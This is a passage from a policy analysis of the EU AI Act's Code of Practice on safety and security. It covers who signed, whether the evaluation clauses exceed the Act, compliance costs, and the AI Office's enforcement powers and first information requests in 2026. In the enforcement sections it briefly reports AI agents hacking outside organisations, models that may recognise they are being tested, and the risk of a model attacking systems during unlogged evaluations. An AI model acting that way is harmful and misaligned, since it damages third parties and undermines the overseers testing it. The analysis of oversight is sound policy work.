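| Signed the whole Code, less likely to make one | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
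| Signed this chapter only and has made a model on CSET's list | xAI |
| Refused to sign | Meta |
| Not on the list | Chinese developers, including Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai |

The Commission's page does not show which signatories make models with systemic risk. Article 52(6) of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of those models while protecting trade secrets. A provider can dispute the classification when it notifies the Commission of a model. When the Commission has instead designated the model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

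A company without a systemic-risk model can still sign the chapter. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says such a company is expected to specify which of its models it will subject to the measures. For most of the fifteen companies in the third row, signing therefore adds little evaluation work unless they later train a much more capable model.

Euronews reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 companies that had signed the whole Code. By September, eight of them had left the list, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission's page does not explain the departures, though signatories may withdraw at any time. None of the eight was a leading developer, so the number of companies that have to apply the evaluation clauses has probably not changed.

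No Chinese developer is on the list. This is not the same as a refusal, because the Code has no deadline for signing. Not signing also does not reduce a company's legal duties. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes the Act's strict obligations as applying to companies that provide AI systems used in the EU. If a Chinese company places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must evaluate the model under Article 55, even if it publishes the parameters.

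Meta had still not signed on 30 July 2026, according to Soares, and was not on the September list. By then it had begun replacing its Llama models with a new family called Muse, whose first model Axios reported in April 2026. Any Muse model with systemic risk that Meta offers in the EU has had to comply from its release, without the extra time that older models get. Meta's refusal therefore matters more in practice now than when the company announced it.

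### The reasons companies gave for signing

Mistral was the first leading developer to commit, and OpenAI followed on 11 July 2025, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board, which represents the member states, approving the text. It wrote in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that signing "reinforces many of the industry-leading safety and transparency measures" it had already developed, and cited its Preparedness Framework, system cards and network of outside red-teamers. A year later, as enforcement approached, OpenAI publicly explained how its practices matched the Code, according to Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026).

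Anthropic gave a similar reason, that the Frameworks required by the Code "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". It also asked for flexibility, because the industry was still developing best practices for assessing systemic risks.

Google signed with more reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it acknowledged that the final text was better than the first version but was still concerned about "steps that slow approvals, or requirements that expose trade secrets". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still needed to read the documents, according to The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). He welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. Nanna-Louise Linde, a Microsoft vice-president, called for simplification in a LinkedIn post quoted by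 CIO Dive.

xAI supported the safety chapter but described other parts of the Act and the Code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It called the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI must therefore demonstrate by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

These announcements are weak evidence of how burdensome the evaluation clauses are, because a company that signs has reason to present the Code as close to what it already does. xAI's choice is better evidence, because the company publicly rejected two chapters but still accepted the one with the evaluation duties.

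### Does the chapter go beyond the Act?

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He said it created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). He did not name the measures in his statement, so he may have been thinking partly of copyright, but the claim can still be tested against the evaluation clauses.

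| Requirement for signatories | Closest text in the Act | Does it go further? |
|---|---|---|
| State-of-the-art evaluations (Measure 3.2) | Article 55(1)(a): protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" | No |
| Red-teaming and attacks on safeguards (Measure 3.2, Appendix 3.3) | Article 55(1)(a): adversarial testing | No |
| Tests during development and after release (Measure 1.2) | Article 55(1)(b): risks from developing, marketing or using the model | Only in its details |
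| Independent external evaluators before release (Appendix 3.5) | Recital 114: "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate | Yes |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | No equivalent | Yes |
| Model Report sent to the AI Office without a request (Commitment 7) | Article 53: documentation of testing and results, on request | Yes |

Meta's claim fails on the testing itself, because Article 55 already requires state-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing, even from companies that refuse the Code. The requirement to keep assessing a model throughout its life also has a clear basis in the Act. Article 55(1)(b), reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, covers risks at each stage, and Recital 114 calls for continuous assessment. The Code's detailed rules on elicitation and staffing specify how to test competently, which the Act leaves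 open.

The claim is right about who does the testing. In Article 55, "state of the art" describes the protocols and tools, not who uses them. Recital 114 does address who tests, and it accepts internal testing where appropriate. The AI Office could argue that only outside testing is "appropriate" for the most dangerous models, but Appendix 3.5 requires outside testing for nearly every model with systemic risk that doesn't qualify as "similarly safe or safer". Measure 3.5 goes further still by requiring companies to give outside researchers free access to released models, an obligation that Article 55 doesn't contain.

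The European Commission's questions and answers on the Code say that it helps companies meet their existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". The Commission is right that the Code binds only companies that sign it, but a voluntary document can still go beyond the law, and Appendix 3.5 goes further than Recital 114. A better defence would have been that Article 56(2) of the Act calls for codes to cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, which leaves room for additional commitments that companies are free to accept or refuse.

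"Far beyond" is still an exaggeration for the evaluation clauses. They add requirements for outside scrutiny and reporting, and a company that seriously tries to find external evaluators but cannot may still release its model.

### The wider objection

Other critics object more to the Code's level of detail and its timing than to any one clause. Mistral was among the European companies that asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, and the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Catenaa's *Meta Won’t Sign EU AI Agreement Due To Add Of Uncertainities* (2025) lists the chip-equipment maker ASML and the aircraft maker Airbus among the companies that signed a letter asking for the Code to be delayed. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*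 that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Together, the critics' arguments make a serious case. Article 55 covers evaluation in one sentence, while the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the Code, 32 of them in this chapter. A company that signs commits to terms that the regulator has not finished interpreting. It has to pay for tests whose results may not be valid and wait for outsiders to run them. These burdens may be too much for a young European company, though large American developers can absorb them.

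Not all trade associations side with the critics. The Digital SME Alliance was asking for more enforcement when it complained of Europe's "silence" after the Hugging Face break-in.

#### Legal uncertainty

Fifteen months after the Code appeared, the Commission published a study that supports part of Kaplan's first complaint. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) interprets Commitment 8, on responsibility within a company, and concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". That measure requires signatories to allocate four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The study analyses the measure's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends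 with a checklist, published long after signatories had first needed to allocate these responsibilities.

Companies were uncertain for nearly as long about who counted as a qualified external evaluator, because the AI Office did not hold its workshop on the question until July 2026. In 2025, a company had to guess whether its usual contractor would qualify.

But refusing to sign does not give a company clearer rules, because Article 55 is even vaguer than the Code. Signatories at least have examples, definitions and a group where they can raise difficult cases. At a meeting on 17 July 2026, signatories and the AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in company frameworks and how data on a model's use after release can support risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Signing adds uncertainty only where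 a commitment has no basis in the Act. For example, it is unclear how many outside evaluators are "an adequate number".

#### Cost and delay

The cost of outside testing depends little on the size of the company, so it takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose an outside team of four charges €1,500 per person per day and spends 20 business days on each of the four fixed risks. Testing one model then costs 4 × 4 × 20 × €1,500 = €480,000, and testing three releases a year costs €1.44 million. That is 2.9% of revenue for a company with a turnover of €50 million, the EU's ceiling for a medium-sized enterprise. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, it is less than 0.01%.

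Delay costs a large developer more than the evaluators' fee. If a new model adds €1 billion a year to revenue, a four-week wait costs about €77 million, or 160 times the fee in this example. Companies can avoid part of that wait by choosing evaluators early.

Google's worry about "approvals" is harder to support from the chapter, because a signatory does not need the AI Office's permission to release a model. The delay comes from the testing, most of which Article 55 would require anyway.

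A two-year postponement would have delayed these costs, but the companies that asked for it had very different interests in the evaluation clauses. The clauses would affect ASML and Airbus mainly through the models they buy, and Mistral signed the whole Code anyway. The Digital Omnibus later gave industrial companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems but did not change the evaluation duty.

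#### Immature science

Anthropic was about to sign the code when it made its remark about best practices, which makes the remark a useful admission. Later evidence supports it, such as METR's failure to get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. If evaluation methods are immature, detailed rules could lock in poor practice, as Anderljung and colleagues had warned.

The chapter deals with this better than its critics suggest. It lets signatories use methods other than the ones it lists, and the drafters removed the numerical targets that would have become outdated fastest. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, so by July 2027, and will invite signatories to sign any new version, which a company can decline if it dislikes the direction the science has taken.

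Some details could still become fixed through habit. The 20 business days in Appendix 3.4 are only an example, but a busy official may treat them as the standard for every test. This risk comes from how the AI Office applies the chapter, and guidance could reduce it.

The criticism that the science is too immature for regulation applies to Article 55 itself, which requires "standardised protocols" that barely exist. The Code is less strict, because Measure 3.2 omits the word "standardised". A company that relied on the Act alone might have to explain which standard it had followed.

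#### Small and open-weight developers

OpenAI wanted compliance to be "as simple and streamlined as possible" for European start-ups. The chapter's recitals go some way towards this. Under them, small and medium-sized enterprises, and the somewhat larger firms that the EU calls small mid-caps, should have simplified ways of complying, and some may be exempt from certain reporting commitments. Smaller signatories can also ask the AI Office for support or resources to arrange external evaluation.

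This relief mostly reduces paperwork. It does not lower the testing standard, so the €480,000 in the example would stay the same unless the AI Office paid part of it. Few companies this small are likely to train a model above the threshold, because the computing power alone is very expensive. The harder cases are well-funded young companies that are too big for the simplified route but still much smaller than Google.

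Signatories that publish their models' parameters, known as open-weight developers, can't rely on safeguards such as filters to make the risk acceptable, because attackers can remove them. They also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Their stricter treatment reflects a real difference in danger.

Openness also has some advantages under the chapter. Publishing a model's parameters gives outside evaluators access to the model after release, and can let other developers use it as a safe reference model. A small laboratory could compare its new model with a well-documented open one and, if the new model qualifies, release it without external evaluators.

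#### Were American companies forced?

The US administration's accusation misdescribes the law, and Meta's refusal is the clearest evidence of that. The administration also objects to the EU's digital rules as a whole. Soares reports that Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act.

The accusation is more convincing as a description of pressure to sign. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's analysis, argues that the "voluntary" Code creates two tiers, because signatories with incomplete measures get a period of good faith and other companies do not. The firm says this period ends on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's date is 2 August 2026. The tiers are less unequal than they look, because the Commission could not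 fine anyone under these rules during that year. Signatories still had the Commission's promise not to reproach them for violating the Act if they had not yet implemented every commitment, an assurance it did not give other companies.

Stelling and colleagues' mapping of company documents, including Meta's, indicates that the large developers were already familiar with most of what the chapter requires. For these companies, the burden is having to do consistently, and under a regulator's oversight, what they had described publicly. The burden is much larger for a company that had never written a safety framework.

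### Complying without signing

A provider that does not sign must meet the same Article 55 duties by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission also expects it to explain how those measures ensure compliance, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's. This applies to xAI for transparency and copyright, and to Meta for the whole Code.

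Suppose a non-signatory tries to meet the evaluation duty with thorough capability tests and red-teaming by its own staff. Its analysis would show no gap against Measure 3.2 but a large one against Appendix 3.5. The company could argue that Recital 114 allows internal testing and describe what makes its testing reliable, such as evaluators who report to an executive outside product development. The Commission could accept the explanation or reply that internal testing is not appropriate for a model this capable. Henna Virkkunen claimed in November 2026 that the Act requires external experts, which suggests that the company should expect the second answer.

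Meta's complaint is strongest here. If non-signatories are compared against the Code, a company that rejected a commitment because the Act does not contain it still has to explain why it doesn't follow that commitment. But a gap analysis is only one example of an acceptable explanation, and the Commission would need a basis in Article 55, not just the Code, to find a breach. A non-signatory that chose different methods with equal care should be able to defend them.

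The Commission says it will focus its enforcement on adherence to the Code where a company has signed. Companies that have not signed may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, so that the AI Office can evaluate them itself. The Commission says this is because it will know less about how these companies comply, and it expects to need details of the changes they make to a model throughout its life. Signatories should also face smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi.

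A signatory that opts out of a chapter can end up in the same position on that subject, because it loses the benefit of the Code for the duties the chapter covers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that most of the relevant providers have signed, which leaves the AI Office few companies to examine in this more demanding way. Refusing the Code's outside testers could lead the regulator to test those companies' models more often.

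## The AI Office's enforcement of the evaluation duty since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to require providers to show how they evaluate their models and to penalize those that evaluate them badly. The AI Office does most of this work and sent its first formal questions within a month.

### From a question to a fine

Suppose a provider releases a powerful model after two weeks of testing. The provider reports that the model failed every hacking task but doesn't say how many attempts the model had. The AI Office doubts the result and wants more information.

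Enforcement would normally begin with a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission may ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In this case it could ask for the number of attempts and the records of each run. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

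If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel. This second kind of evaluation does not require an earlier request for information, and "in particular" suggests that it does not strictly require an alert either.

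Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can then ask a provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently broken the rules, withheld information, refused access to a model or ignored a requested measure.

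| Provision | Power | What it could mean for a provider that tested too little |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | It must hand over its test records |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model | The AI Office or its experts repeat the tests |
| Article 93 | Request measures | It may have to add safeguards or stop selling the model |
| Article 101 | Impose a fine | It may pay up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

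Article 93 lets the Commission ask providers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the representatives that non-EU companies must appoint. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. The Commission therefore has no express power to tell the provider in the example to rerun its hacking tests properly. It would have to test the model itself, restrict its sale or threaten a fine under Article 101, which covers infringements of any relevant provision.

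During a structured dialogue, a formal discussion with the AI Office, a provider can also offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding. A promise to improve testing might not qualify, because testing measures a risk without reducing it. Most providers would probably rather repeat a test than face a fine, so this possible gap in the Commission's powers matters most when a provider is prepared to go to court.

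### How large a fine would have to be

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of that turnover, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Whether that is enough to deter a large company depends on how likely a fine is and how large it would probably be. In the earlier example, a model adds €1 billion a year to revenue, so a four-week delay costs about €77 million. If the €20 billion company skipped four weeks of testing that Article 55 required, the maximum fine of €600 million would outweigh the gain only if the company thought it had more than about a 13% chance of paying it (77/600). If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, or €60 million, skipping the tests would be profitable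 even if the company were certain to be fined.

This comparison overstates the benefit of skipping evaluations because it counts revenue, not profit, and leaves out the risk of a recall. It still shows that a modest fine would do little by itself to stop a large developer from rushing a release. Article 101 requires fines to be dissuasive and proportionate, which gives the Commission grounds to consider what a company gained by testing too little.

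The Commission must also take into account any commitments a company has made in a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify whether these should raise or lower a fine, though signatories tend to assume they will lower it. A signatory that followed the Safety and Security chapter and still missed a danger has a good case for leniency, but one that promised state-of-the-art tests and didn't run them may have made its position worse. The Court of Justice makes the final decision on the amount and can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

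### What the Commission can demand when it tests a model

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, two weeks before the first requests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

When the Commission orders access to a model, it must specify in its decision the technical means of access, the components covered, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot grant access through a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. The provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

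The access must suit the purpose of the test, and the regulation gives a long list of possibilities:

- the interface through which customers' software uses the model
- the source code
- the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training)
- the infrastructure that hosts it
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running

The Commission may ask for access to everything that the provider's own employees can use, and more. This is broader than the access Anthropic gave METR, whose staff cannot see the model's architecture. It would also let testers adjust a model's activations to counter its awareness of being tested.

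#### Switching off the logs

The Commission can require a provider to disable any logging that would record its access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could work out from the test questions what officials suspected. Appendix 3.5 of the chapter also protects external evaluators' data, but those evaluators can only refuse permission and cannot require the provider to turn logging off.

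The July incidents made the risk of this protection obvious. A provider without logs may not notice if a model starts attacking outside systems during a Commission test. The rule applies only "to the extent necessary", so the Commission could stop the provider from recording prompts and answers but keep alarms on outgoing network traffic. It would then need its own staff to watch the runs. The UK AI Security Institute's experience with Mythos 5 shows that a government tester can also let a model do damage.

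#### Who may test for the Commission

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. To judge their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether an expert has already done evaluations for the Commission. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. A provider can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not qualify.

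This check is wider than the one in the Code, which concerns only ties between an evaluator and the signatory that hires it. METR and Apollo Research both work with OpenAI and Anthropic, so their contracts would count against them even in an evaluation of a Google model. The Commission must consider such contracts but doesn't have to reject the expert. Rejecting everyone with a recent contract would exclude many of the people who know best how to test these models.

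The Commission can find experts by publishing a call and keeping a standing list of those who qualify, by appointing members of the scientific panel directly, or by using the EU's ordinary procurement rules. A standing list would save the most time, because the Commission could appoint testers as soon as a worrying model appeared.

#### Acting before the case is proved

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It must make a prima facie finding of an infringement (one that looks sound on first examination), and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

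This partly answers Torchio and Goodgeri's complaint that the AI Office may receive a Model Report only on the day of release. If the report showed that a company had hardly tested a model that could help with biological weapons, the Commission could act without waiting for a full investigation. But stopping a first release would be harder, because the Commission would have to find an infringement while the model was still in development, a stage the Act largely exempts.

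A provider might also challenge the Commission's power to block a product. Articles 92 and 101 authorise the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements" and "procedural safeguards", and a block arguably goes beyond both. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only makes this possible in an emergency.

The ordinary route to a fine is slower. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can see the Commission's file and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. A provider could therefore be fined in the 2030s for a poor evaluation in 2026, for example if an accident revealed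 what the tests had missed.

### The first requests

Sources disagree about when the first requests went out, who received them and whether a company had to reply.

The best-supported date for the AI Office's first requests for information is 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives this date and the document's title, "Simple request for information". Mätzler is a partner at a firm that represents providers in the EU, so he is likely to have seen one of the requests. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them, so the later date could at most apply to a further batch.

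The figure of 30 does not show how many companies had to explain their safety testing. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data because they had neither published the required summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Mätzler likewise says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.

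Arab48 instead links the replies of more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to safety and security. It probably confuses the two sets, since the Code's drafters expected far fewer providers to have models with systemic risk.

The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its requests. In an interview summarised in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen said that some developers had received no request because officials had been talking closely with them in recent months. A later agency report, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, named OpenAI and Anthropic. In November Virkkunen said that the requests had gone to all the main AI companies, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Her statements are hard to reconcile unless the Commission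 contacted the remaining companies in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly received the safety questions, but it is unclear whether Google, Meta or Mistral did.

#### Does a "simple request" have to be answered?

A provider of a general-purpose model must answer a request from the AI Office, despite the title. The confusion comes from Article 75 of the Act, under which, Mondaq explains, the AI Office also supervises certain AI systems, meaning finished products. For those systems, it can send either a simple request, which a company may ignore, or a formal decision.

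Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request or for giving a misleading answer. A company that treated the August letter as optional would have risked the same maximum fine as one that had not evaluated its model.

#### What the AI Office asked about evaluation

According to Nemko Digital, the AI Office asked companies what access they gave external evaluators and what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations. It also asked how companies monitored the use of their models after release and how they stopped people or other AI systems from stealing a model.

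The question about recommendations goes slightly beyond the chapter, which does not require signatories to follow evaluators' advice. If a company has to explain to a regulator why it rejected one recommendation, it will find it harder to ignore the next.

The reported questions concern who tests models and under what conditions, which companies can answer from contracts and correspondence. Officials would need run records or access to the model to check how thoroughly a company elicited its model's abilities or whether its results were valid. The first requests therefore cover the parts of the chapter that are easiest to verify. For providers that have not signed the Code, they also concern practices that Article 55 does not clearly require.

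Poor evaluations of models released before August 2025 are not yet infringements, because those models are still in their transition period. The AI Office therefore cannot yet penalise these evaluations, even when it learns of them from the answers.

### What followed

Virkkunen announced in Dublin in October that enforcement had begun. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's account of the same report, adds that the AI Office found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

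"Investigating" is a loose description. The subjects Virkkunen listed in Dublin, including security and external evaluation, were the same as in the August requests. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions specifically about the incidents. It asked how many had occurred, which were in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards.

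By then every company had answered the August requests and officials were analysing the replies. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that opening an investigation was also possible, according to ECO. By early December 2026, no Commission model evaluation, formal proceeding or fine under these rules had become public. Some of this work could be happening without public notice, since the regulation lets the Commission use its other powers before it opens proceedings.

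Virkkunen also acknowledged that the Commission had received incident reports from the companies but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This weakens enforcement that relies on questioning companies, because a provider can answer honestly and still leave out an incident it never noticed. An evaluation run by the AI Office would not depend on what the company knew.

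#### Building the capacity to test

The Commission has begun preparing to run such evaluations. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that it added 38 staff to the AI Office. The chapter's chairs had asked for 100 staff in the safety unit alone. Mätzler reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. According to Arab48, Virkkunen has also pointed to the 60 experts on the scientific panel and to guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how long it takes.

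etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission said it was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission needs these environments if it wants to use its right to a model's weights, because losing a copy would cause the kind of leak the chapter is meant to prevent. Without them, it would have to test on the provider's own systems, where it is harder to keep the tests secret from the provider.

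The AI Office now has reporting channels for whistleblowers, for complaints and for companies that build products on others' models, which may help it decide which models to test. The whistleblower channel partly makes up for the Code's weak whistleblower protection, since staff who know that a company cut its testing short can tell the AI Office confidentially.

The AI Office can also influence testing by explaining the Code. The October study of Commitment 8, on responsibility within companies, includes a checklist that officials could turn into questions for an Article 91 request. It also covers Measure 8.2, which requires companies to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. For the evaluation clauses, the closest counterpart is the report of the AI Office's workshop on who qualifies as an external evaluator. A similar checklist for elicitation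 would be more useful, because signatories have the most freedom to decide how much elicitation is enough.

### How hard to push

Before August the AI Office's supervision was "very cooperative", in Mätzler's words, and it still prefers to talk to companies first, for practical reasons. Until it had legal powers, it depended on what companies offered. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the Commission about the summer's incidents before the public knew. If companies expected every admission to lead to a fine, they might have lawyers review each message first, and officials would learn less, and later.

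That month, this approach also proved to be limited by companies' willingness to cooperate. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without reaching agreement on access, while the UK AI Security Institute had already tested it. The Digital SME Alliance's complaint about Europe's "silence" after the Hugging Face break-in was partly fair, because officials were talking to the companies but nobody outside could tell what they were asking for.

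Virkkunen's public statements have become sharper. She told journalists that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, though she suspected that some of these warnings were marketing. That position is stricter than the Code, which would let OpenAI release a model it rated Critical if safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable. She also saw a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release insufficiently tested products. Article 55 already prohibits this, and the AI Office could look for evidence of it in the testing dates that companies report.

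Excusing companies from formal requests because they have been cooperative is a mistake, even if cooperation in general is sensible. On the most natural reading of Article 101, the fine for misleading information applies to replies under Article 91, so a company that gives a misleading answer in an informal meeting may not risk a fine. The AI Office also has to gather information under Article 91 and find it insufficient before it can evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance, and an informal conversation doesn't meet that condition. Sending a formal request to every provider with a systemic-risk model would treat them equally and take the Office little effort, and it could still meet with them afterward.

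MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading companies are calling for industry-led safety standards. If these became harmonised standards under the Act, a company that followed them would gain a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not provide. The standards could also supply the "standardised protocols" mentioned in Article 55, but they would let the companies help decide how much testing the regulator could expect of them.

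#### The American obstacle

Most of the models the AI Office would want to test belong to American companies, and the US government can affect whether Europeans can use them. In June 2026 Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that Virkkunen replied that Europe was a trusted partner. A month later, Bertuzzi's *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the Commission as relying on negotiated access to such models.

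The June order shows that the US government could forbid a company to hand over a model's weights if the Commission demanded them, although the order did not concern the AI Act. The company would then be deliberately refusing access, which is punishable under Article 101, while obeying its own government. The Commission could fine it or restrict the model in the EU, but a restriction would also take the model away from European customers, including those who use it to defend their networks. A fine would probably also lead to a trade dispute, because the US administration has already complained about the Code.

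The regulation lets the Commission reduce this risk by choosing the least intrusive access that suits the test. A hacking evaluation through the ordinary interface, with the filters switched off, needs no copy of the weights and could run on the company's own servers. Starting with such evaluations would let the AI Office find out whether its testers, contracts and monitoring work before it needs them urgently for a dangerous model.
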